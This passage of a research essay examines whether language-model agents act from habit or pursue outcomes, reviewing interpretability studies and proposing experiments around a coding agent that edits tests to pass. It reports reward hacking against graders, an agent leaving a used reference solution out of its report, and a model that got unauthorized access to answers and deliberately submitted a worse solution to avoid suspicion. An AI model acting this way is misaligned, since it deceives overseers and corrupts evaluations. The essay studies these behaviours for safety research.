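A model's reasoning trace can also conflict with its action. In an experiment on an earlier version of Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed activity patterns associated with the model's awareness of being evaluated. Misbehavior increased moderately across 200 test scenarios. In the scenarios where it increased most, the model often identified the relevant concern in its reasoning, but then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its response. The suppression also made the model's output worse in general, and suppressing arbitrary patterns had smaller effects in the same direction, so general disruption may explain some of this result. Still, when a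 coding agent writes "I shouldn't change the tests", that alone doesn't show that the thought influences what it does.

### Graders that go unmentioned

A model may also represent a grader without writing about it. Anthropic looked for this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into short verbal descriptions. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, translated the activations at 50 random points in each, and had another model judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions concerned a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading, the model appeared to adapt its behavior to game the grader.

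Such rates depend heavily on sampling and on rare errors. If 1% of the points in an episode involve a grader, the chance that 50 random points include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

so the method would miss most of these episodes. Mistakes push the figure the other way. If the tool wrongly described a grader at just one point in 1,000, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of the episodes in which the model never represented one. That is about the rate that Anthropic found. The company has some confidence from other early experiments that the tool is not simply inventing graders, but it does not trust the exact figures.

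Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, contains a more detailed analysis of a somewhat different version of the model. The analysis concentrated on coding tasks, which Anthropic sorted by the risk that a model would exploit a language-model grader. Awareness of graders was more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, about 24% of episodes in those tasks showed unwritten awareness and 6% showed exploitative awareness.

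One transcript from the same model shows what activations can add to a trace. A coding agent was working in a repository whose history contained the finished reference solution, and no rule forbade looking at it. In its written reasoning, the agent mentioned the solution and defended matching it as sensible engineering. The translated activations described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. The agent did not mention the solution in its final report. Anthropic cautions that such translations can be wrong, and that by themselves they show only which concepts the model associates with its situation.

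The company therefore checked the translations with a simpler method. It recorded the model's activations on a prompt about an assistant writing code, then on versions of the prompt that added that this was training or that the code would be graded. The difference in activations between the original prompt and each version gives a direction in activation space. In the high-risk tasks, activations from the episodes that the translation tool had flagged lay further along these directions than activations from the other episodes.

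Awareness of graders also increased during training, mainly in the high-risk tasks, much as o3's later checkpoints wrote more often about what authorities prefer. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also detected an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes than the translation tool did. In Opus 4.8, open speculation about graders appeared fairly early in training and was no longer evident in the finished model. A decline in such remarks is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped representing graders.

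### Suppressing the thought of a grader

Anthropic tested whether this awareness affects behavior by suppressing it during high-risk coding tasks. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct less, and said less often that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell. The content of its solutions seemed largely unaffected, though Anthropic did not quantify this.

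Some of the model's style therefore depended on its representation of a grader. That representation could be a cue, so the dependence doesn't show that approval is the model's goal. The model may recognize a graded session and add the caveats that earned high scores in such sessions, without anticipating their effect. An outcome-sensitive habit that stores a response for each kind of grader would do the same.

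Awareness of graders was only about 3% in real coding sessions at Anthropic, according to Digital Applied. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the stylistic habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of graders declined only modestly. These results suggest that both awareness of graders and other cues in the training prompts encourage the habits.

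Anthropic suggests learning more about reward hacking by strengthening a model's representation of a grader and checking whether the model exploits its tests more. With the coding agent, it would help to run this experiment both in sessions where only the test results count and in sessions where an engineer reads the patch. If the representation is a simple cue for editing tests, test edits should increase in both kinds of session. If the agent combines the representation with information about what the particular grader rewards, they should increase only in the first kind.

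### A useful key and a useless one

Researchers can also study activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it, as Guo and colleagues found in their household games.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with tests of behavior in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time toward a goal. It chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit tied to one layout or direction.

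They then added a key to some grids, with these results:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | none present |

Fetching a key to open a door looks like outcome-seeking, because the key is useful only for opening the door. Yet when there was no door and the key was useless, 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves still took it closer to the key. Such moves made up only about 3% of the total, so the attraction was weak. When two routes were equally good, the agent favored the one with the key.

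Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This could be a habit triggered by seeing a key. It could equally be context-inferred goal pursuit, with the model acting as a game player would, since players often pick up keys in case they turn out to be useful. An experimenter could replace the key with a meaningless symbol that also opens doors. If the agent still fetched the symbol when it needed it but ignored it otherwise, the association would explain why it was drawn to keys it didn't need, and fetching a needed key would look more like a means to an end. The experimenter would then have to vary what players usually do with keys to distinguish habit from context-inferred goal pursuit.

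### Information that is readable but unused

The probes recovered a rough map from the agent's activations. Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict what a square contained from the activations and the square's coordinates. It was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on grids of that size. On average, the map placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it showed walls imprecisely.

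On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal according to the decoded map, as were about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of the agreement between the moves and the map would arise by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a mistaken move would often count as optimal even on a map with the goal in the wrong place.

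A different probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model wrote its reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. With the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The earlier activations predicted sequences of five or more moves better than the later ones did. Writing out the reasoning apparently shifted the activations from the wider route toward the immediate choice. The accuracy of the general map also fell, from 75% to 60%.

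Random guessing is a low baseline, however. A probe that detected only that the goal lay to the right could predict five moves to the right and sometimes be correct. Beating it shows that the activations contain information about future moves, but not necessarily that the model has computed those moves one by one.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information the probes decode by transplanting activations from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. Changing a single layer at the points in the text where they had decoded the map had no effect on the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product at those points, or the model may store the same information in many places, so that altering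 one copy makes no difference. These preliminary experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

### A direction for being on the right track

Some internal signals do affect behavior, but they may not concern a goal. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal of whether a model's present approach is likely to succeed. They used 300 invented conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies with +1 or −1. At some point the assistant discovers the rule. In the first paragraph after the discovery, Jiang and colleagues compared the activations h of the model Qwen3-8B before and after the text met the rule:

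v = mean(h after) − mean(h before)

The resulting direction v is the value axis. On rules not used to construct it, the axis correctly ranked pairs of texts, one from before the rule was met and one from after, more than 95% of the time.

The axis also generalized to other tasks. On difficult math problems, activations were higher along it when the model expressed confidence in its answer, and they dropped just before the model wrote something like "wait" and changed course. On programming problems, they were higher for correct code than for corrupted versions of it.

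To test whether the axis affects the model's behavior, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations while it worked. Steering toward high value made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack, and it wrote code with fewer comments. Steering toward low value made it backtrack more and write longer solutions with rambling comments.

Outcome-seeking requires an estimate of whether the current approach will work. In a hierarchical policy, the upper level could use this estimate to determine when to interrupt a routine, as in the interruptible agents of Sutton and colleagues. But a low estimate could also trigger the word "wait" by habit, without any comparison of alternatives. And an activation direction that changes backtracking does not necessarily represent confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning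 Models* (2026) reports that directions extracted from a model's confidence could control how likely it was to backtrack, but directions extracted from its commitment to an answer could not effectively control the confidence it expressed.

Jiang and colleagues also found that training can change a word's position on the axis. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over other words in a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value of the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When the trained copies used that word to name variables, they wrote code with fewer comments, as if they had become more confident in an unrelated task.

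Raising the value of an option in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues infer that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, rather than how desirable something is. They also examined a case closer to graders, a model that other researchers had trained to treat an invented company as an evaluator. Mentioning the company raised the value signal only after that training. This may be because the model expected reward from an evaluation, or because evaluations had clearer standards of success.

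They studied mainly one model and did not ask whether pretraining or later training creates the axis. They acknowledge that their direction may include quirks of the guessing games they built it from.

### What reward training finds already in place

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, did address where such a signal comes from. They used reinforcement learning to train several language models in a maze of emoji without obvious emotional associations, such as a ruler and a receipt. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty and a third neither. They extracted one direction for reward and another for punishment from the activations on moves that led to each emoji, and the two directions were nearly opposite.

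Outside the maze, adding the punishment direction made models describe their own state more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty. It also made words about failure and impossibility more likely. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis, meaning a representation of how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals. They don't claim that the models feel anything. The results held when they swapped the symbols' rewards, and across different model families, sizes and training algorithms.

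The same directions also worked in models that had never trained in the maze, and the effects appeared in models that had only been pretrained. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that reward training used an existing axis rather than creating one. The axis responded to the rewarded symbols only after maze training, so training appears to have connected those symbols to an existing representation of success and failure.

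This supports part of the idea that models inherit a general drive from pretraining. The base model already has a common measure of how things are going, and reward in one setting can attach to it. If many training environments attach their rewards to the same measure, learning in one could affect behavior in others, which Meinke's model requires for a general drive to win. The finding would also fit context-inferred goal pursuit, because predicting a story involves tracking how its characters are faring. Like earlier results on amplification, it suggests that reward training builds on what the base model already has.

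But a model can have a measure of success without having a drive, since the measure can serve whichever goal is active. A drive would lead the model to seek the rewarded symbol, or reward in general, in settings where it had never trained. Han doubts that the trained models like the rewarded symbol outside the maze, though the team has not tested this rigorously. The effects also largely persisted when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, so finding this axis in a model provides little evidence about whether reward made it seek anything.

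Steering results for the coding agent would need the same caution. If an experimenter steers the agent toward low welfare and it stops editing tests, it might no longer aim to pass them, but it might also have become too unsure to finish the edit, or more inclined to refuse. The experimenter could check whether the agent also became slower to make honest repairs. If it did, the steering probably changed its confidence or mood rather than its goal.

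Steering can provide more specific evidence when it changes where an agent goes, not just how confidently it moves. In earlier work on a small network that solved mazes, TurnTrout found a direction in its activations that steered it toward the top right corner of many different mazes. A comparable result for a language model would be a direction that made it pursue a different outcome, using whatever means were available in a new situation.

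### Planning without pretraining

If a language model does plan, it could have acquired the ability in pretraining, where it learned to predict people who plan. Reinforcement can also produce planning on its own. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Looking ahead helps because a wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned only from reward, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves.

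Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network that solved box-pushing puzzles. For each square, the probes read which way the network would later move onto it or push a box off it. They revealed plans that formed over several steps of internal computation, before the network carried them out. When the researchers altered the representations of these plans, the network followed the altered plan. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it ties the information to the network's choices. The plans emerged around the point in training when the network began to solve more puzzles if given extra time to compute.

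The result refutes the idea that reinforcement can only produce cue-driven responses. It also means that foresight in the coding agent would not by itself be evidence for context-inferred goal pursuit, since reward training might have produced that foresight. But the Sokoban network's architecture was well suited to repeated computation on a grid, and language models may learn differently. The network also looked ahead only within a single game, and planning how to push boxes gave it no reason to seek reward elsewhere.

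## Can any experiment separate the accounts?

Bush and colleagues showed that a Sokoban-playing network used its plans by altering them. Arghal and colleagues tried a similar intervention on a language model, but the results were inconclusive. Most evidence about language models therefore still comes from their behavior. Several sound arguments suggest that behavior alone cannot show what produced it, but they do not rule out useful experiments.

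### What a stored policy can imitate

For any finite set of tests, some stored policy passes them all. Someone could work out what a planner would do in each test and give the agent a list of situations and responses, which it could follow without predicting anything. If the coding agent's training included sessions with restored test files, unread scores and human reviewers, it could have learned a separate response to each.

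Such a list quickly becomes very long. Suppose an agent can face 1,000 situations and pursue 1,000 goals, with 10 actions available each time. A list needs 1,000,000 entries, one for every pairing of a situation with a goal. A planner can use the same knowledge for every goal, so it needs only 10,000 facts about what each action does in each situation, plus a description of each goal. The LessWrong post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* similarly argues that an infinite look-up table could imitate an agent, but real models have limited memory. Experimenters can exploit this limit by drawing tests, after training ends, from a family too large for the model to have stored.

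But a habit needs few entries if it sorts situations the right way. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated two habits of this kind in a simplified version of the two-stage gambling task. Button A leads to machine *a* 80% of the time and to machine *b* otherwise, and button B does the reverse. One machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap every 50 trials. As in the original task, switching buttons after a win that followed a rare transition counts as a sign of planning.

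The first habit, called "reward-as-cue", produces the same switch. It presses A after a win on *a* or a loss on *b*, and B after a win on *b* or a loss on *a*. These four responses stay the same when the machines swap, and the agent never predicts where a button leads. Only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials, so researchers can tell the two apart by analysing the effects of several past trials.

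The second habit, called "latent-state", is harder to detect. The agent estimates which machine is currently better and presses the button for it. Starting from even odds, and ignoring the small chance of a swap, one win on *b* raises its confidence in *b* to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%, and a second win raises it to 94%. This agent won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's, even over several trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting a model of each to the choices, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while people typically complete about 200 trials.

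For that reason, and because experimenters usually explain the task to people in advance, Akam and colleagues doubt that these habits account for most of the published human results. They are more concerned about animals that have been trained for a long time. A language model that has made many thousands of scored attempts is in a similar position to these animals.

One of their remedies is to occasionally reverse which button leads to which machine, so that a win on *b* no longer shows which button to press. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later version of the task with such reversals. An equivalent for the coding agent would vary what determines the score and, independently, which methods can affect it. In some sessions the grader would restore edited test files, and in others it would block code that recognizes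 a test. An agent that only learned to edit test files whenever tests count would choose badly in sessions where the grader restores them. It could still learn a response to each combination, but every additional factor multiplies the number of combinations.

### Splitting behavior into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Suppose an experimenter knew what an agent would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even this would not reveal the agent's goal. They were writing about inferring what people want, but the proof applies to any policy. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. Any pair that satisfies

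p(R) = π

explains the policy π. For every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes the equation true.

Three pairs of a planner and a reward function R always fit an agent's policy π exactly. In the first, R is zero everywhere and the planner produces π whatever the reward. In the second, R gives 1 to the action the agent actually takes and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the sign of that reward and has the planner pick the action with the lowest. The first pair describes the coding agent as acting purely from habit, the second as wanting to perform each of its actions, and the third as hating everything it does.

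Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Each of the three pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as any explanation of that policy can be. Any more sensible pair also has an about equally simple counterpart with the opposite goal and the opposite planner. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and argue only that their result holds for reasonable languages.

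Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help unless we assume something about how well it plans. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything, maximizes its utility and generalizes perfectly, but that language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Researchers who study animals can rely on background knowledge, for example, that a hungry rat almost certainly wants food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

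The three pairs predict the same behavior everywhere, so someone who knew the whole policy could predict the agent's behavior without choosing among them. Experimenters have seen only a small part of the policy, so explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next one. Choosing among those explanations requires assumptions, such as that the agent understood a message and did not act against its own goal.

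In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that studying a network's activations would remove the need for such assumptions. A researcher first has to decide what counts as the goal. The coding agent might aim to pass these particular tests, pass any tests, or end the session with a success message, and a probe for one goal could miss the others. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is only a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective measure.

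That conclusion is too strong for the accounts compared here. When editing no longer produces a pass but a pass is still valuable, an outcome-sensitive habit keeps editing and a planner tries something else, however an observer describes them. But the point about defining goals does apply to revaluation tests, where the experimenter has to devalue the right version of the goal.

### What competence at many goals proves

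A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) appears to support the opposite conclusion, that some behavior does reveal what is inside an agent. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and rules that never change. The agent sees the state completely and has at least two actions. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and always responds to the same goal and history in the same way. For every goal made of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

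Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of this probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

for n greater than 1. If P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. The longer the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurately its choices reveal how its environment works.

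The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an edit to a test file survives until grading 70% of the time. The experimenter offers the agent two ways to succeed over its next 100 edits. It can start with action A and have at most k of the edits survive, or start with action B and have more than k survive. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. As k rises from 0 to 100, the agent's first action changes from B to A at around k = 70, which reveals the survival probability.

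Real coding agents don't meet these conditions, because they choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to cover both, and shows that an agent needs to succeed at far fewer goals than the original required. For agents that choose at random, the extension requires δ to be below one half. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) gives a similar result for partly visible environments that the experimenter can reset and probe repeatedly, as many software tasks allow.

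The requirement that the agent be competent at many goals is harder to relax. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needing only to achieve goals in a single step need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities. An agent trained for one outcome also needs to know much less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show that the best policy for a single reward function reveals exactly n log m bits about an environment with n states and m actions, which is also the number of bits needed to list the policy's action in each state. This assumes that every possible environment is equally likely beforehand. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the policy reveals 2,000 bits, whereas a full description of the environment takes almost four million probabilities.

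Guo and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to train agents on several goals in the same situation. Their best household agent still solved fewer than half of the goal pairs, but competence at every goal may not be necessary. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate world model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

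An agent can meet every condition of the theorem without consulting a world model when it chooses. The theorem shows that an observer can calculate the model from the agent's choices. A huge list with the right action for every goal and history would also meet the conditions, and an observer could extract a world model from it, though using the list involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The theorem therefore rules out an agent that is good at many long goals and has learned nothing about consequences, but it can't distinguish a planner from a good enough outcome-sensitive habit.

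An agent can also hold information that its choices don't reflect. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the language model gpt-oss-20b on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway. To measure such failures more generally, they used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value the model loses by taking its chosen action instead of the one that looks best given those beliefs.

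Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimates of its position became less certain after reasoning, so the improvement did not come from better knowledge of the grid. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on information it already had. The gaps are rough estimates. In positions not used for fitting, the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing.

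### Crossing the cue with the outcome

A revaluation test alone also cannot show why someone keeps working for a devalued outcome. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, point out that the cause could be a strong habit, weak goal-directed control, or both. In their experiment, 90 people earned gold and silver coins in a version of the gambling task and then learned that the container for one kind of coin was full. People who had shown more signs of planning earlier were more likely to stop paying for choices that could only earn the useless coins. Signs of simple reward learning did not predict who would stop. In this task, at least, continuing to respond seems to reflect weak planning rather than a strong habit.

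An experimenter can measure the two influences separately by crossing them. In half the coding agent's runs, the cue is present, meaning the agent sees a failing test and an editable test file. In the other half, ordinary prose reports the failure and the expected values are in a spreadsheet. Within each half, a pass earns credit in some runs and is worthless in others. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate the share of runs in which the agent alters an expected value.

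| Policy | Cue, valued | Cue, devalued | No cue, valued | No cue, devalued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Outcome-seeker | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Half the episodes of each | 80% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| One policy that adds the two influences | 80% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| A policy that needs both | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first two policies are easy to distinguish. The third and fourth give identical rates, although one agent switches between two ways of acting and the other always acts the same way. In the fourth policy, the cue and the value of a pass each add 35 percentage points to a base rate of 10%.

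Repeated choices within an episode can separate these two. Suppose each episode contains two opportunities to edit, with the cue present and the outcome devalued. If the agent follows the habit throughout half of its episodes and seeks the outcome in the other half, it edits both times in

0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 32.5%

of episodes. If it has a 45% chance of editing each time, independently of what it did before, the figure is 0.45² = 20.25%. In 200 episodes, that is 65 double edits against about 40. With four opportunities the difference is much larger, 20.5% against 4.1%.

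This calculation assumes that the first edit doesn't make the second more likely. Language models tend to repeat actions that already appear in their context, so a policy that adds the two influences could also produce too many double edits. To rule this out, the experimenter could save an episode just before the second opportunity, remove the first edit from the history and let the model choose many times from that point. Across many saved episodes, an agent that switches should produce two clusters, with editing rates near 80% and 10%, while an agent that adds the influences should stay near 45%. But if the switching agent chooses again between habit and outcome-seeking before every action, the two policies give the same probabilities in every sequence, so counting edits can't distinguish them.

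The last row of the table, where the agent needs both the cue and the outcome, raises a different problem. An outcome-sensitive habit and a hierarchical policy can both give 80, 10, 10 and 10%, because each needs a familiar cue and a pass worth having. Two other rows of the earlier prediction table can separate them, both with the cue present:

| Change | Outcome-sensitive habit | Hierarchical policy |
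|---|---|---|
| A pass loses its value just after the agent opens the test file | about 10% finish the edit | nearly all finish the edit |
| A pass keeps its value, but the grader restores the test file | 80% still edit | about 10% edit, and the others mostly try another routine |

A hierarchy that reconsiders after every command and relies on stored values would behave like the outcome-sensitive habit in both rows, so the experimenter would need other evidence that the agent treats the commands as a unit. Context-inferred goal pursuit can also produce 80, 10, 10 and 10%, if the failing test is what makes a corner-cutting character likely. In that case, the row that changes the implied character but keeps the cue is the one that can separate the accounts.

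### What gets in the way

These designs assume that each manipulation changes only one thing, but a message that devalues passing may also act as a cue for careful work. One remedy is to define a code word at the start of each session. In half of the sessions "amber" would mean that tests count, and in the other half that they don't. If value matters, the editing rate will depend on what the word means in that session, whereas if the word itself is the cue, the rate will be tied to the word regardless of its meaning. The experimenter also has to check in each run that the devaluation worked.

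A model that recognizes the test is a bigger problem, because the result can then mean the opposite of what it seems to mean. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model had to choose between the users' preference and a grader's. It sided with the users, which would look like loyalty to them if only its actions were counted, but its stated reason was that it expected graders to reward that choice. They also describe a case from Anthropic in which a version of Claude Mythos got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

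A test that changes the outcome's value in the middle of a routine also depends on knowing when the agent made its choice, which may be well before the first command. Okcu and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and made it choose an action immediately. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model also stated a decision, its preference had almost always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. An experimenter who waits for the model to state its decision may therefore change the outcome's value too late.

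Different accounts may also be true of one model in different contexts. Suppose the coding agent edits by habit in Python projects and seeks credit in JavaScript projects. Averaging the results from equal numbers of both would give 80, 45, 45 and 10%, though no single project shows that pattern. Turner and Balleine's rats showed this kind of split between two signals. Analyzing each kind of project separately solves the problem only if the experimenter guesses which difference matters.

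### A profile or a verdict

Given these difficulties, researchers could report how much a model's behavior changes under each manipulation, in each kind of task, instead of trying to decide whether it acts from habit or seeks outcomes. Højmark and colleagues take a step in this direction by treating reward-seeking as a matter of degree for a specified set of inputs. Akam and colleagues similarly suggest that planning and stored values are better seen as parts of a spectrum than as two categories.

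For the coding agent in the last row of the table, such a profile would record that removing either the cue or the value of a pass lowers the editing rate in repository tasks from 80% to 10%. It would also include the results for restored test files, late messages and implied characters, and the column for accounting tasks would stay empty until someone tested them. Researchers could compare these figures between models, or between checkpoints of one model, without first agreeing on what a goal is. They could also see changes that a single label would hide, such as an increase in a model's sensitivity to graders while its dependence on cues stays the same.

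One objection is that people most need forecasts for situations nobody has tested. Two agents can have the same profile in repository tasks and behave very differently in the finance department. One has only a stored response to failing tests and does the accounts honestly, while the other plans and looks for a flaw in the script that checks its totals. If the profile has no results for finance work, a manager deciding whether to give the agent access to the accounts needs to know what produces its behavior.

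The objection is right, but knowing the mechanism would not be enough either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an AI system that plans with a world model, has a known goal and correctly predicts the effects of its actions where it was trained. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Two causal models fit everything that happens to ordinary patients, 40% of whom do well on the first treatment and 60% on the second. Then some patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Under one model, 20% of these patients do well on the first treatment and 80% on the second. Under the other model, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's past behavior can't show which model it has learned, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose.

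Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which past behavior rules out some choices in a new environment. This is more likely when the new conditions were common in training, so forecasts are weakest where conditions are most unfamiliar. Even if we correctly concluded that the coding agent is a planner who wants credit, we therefore still wouldn't know what it would do with the accounts, because that also depends on what it believes about the checking script.

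A profile is the better way to report what researchers have measured, but the accounts are most useful for predicting the results of new tests. Researchers could fit each account to part of a profile and write down its predictions for the remaining tests before running them. Brown and Young tested their model of goal generalization in much the same way. For the coding agent, researchers could fit the accounts to its repository tasks, then test their predictions first on a copy of the accounting system. If an account predicted the agent's behavior there, researchers would have more reason to trust it on the next unfamiliar task. Where a mistake could be irreversible and no realistic copy exists, the manager should plan for the worst behavior predicted by any account that still fits the evidence.
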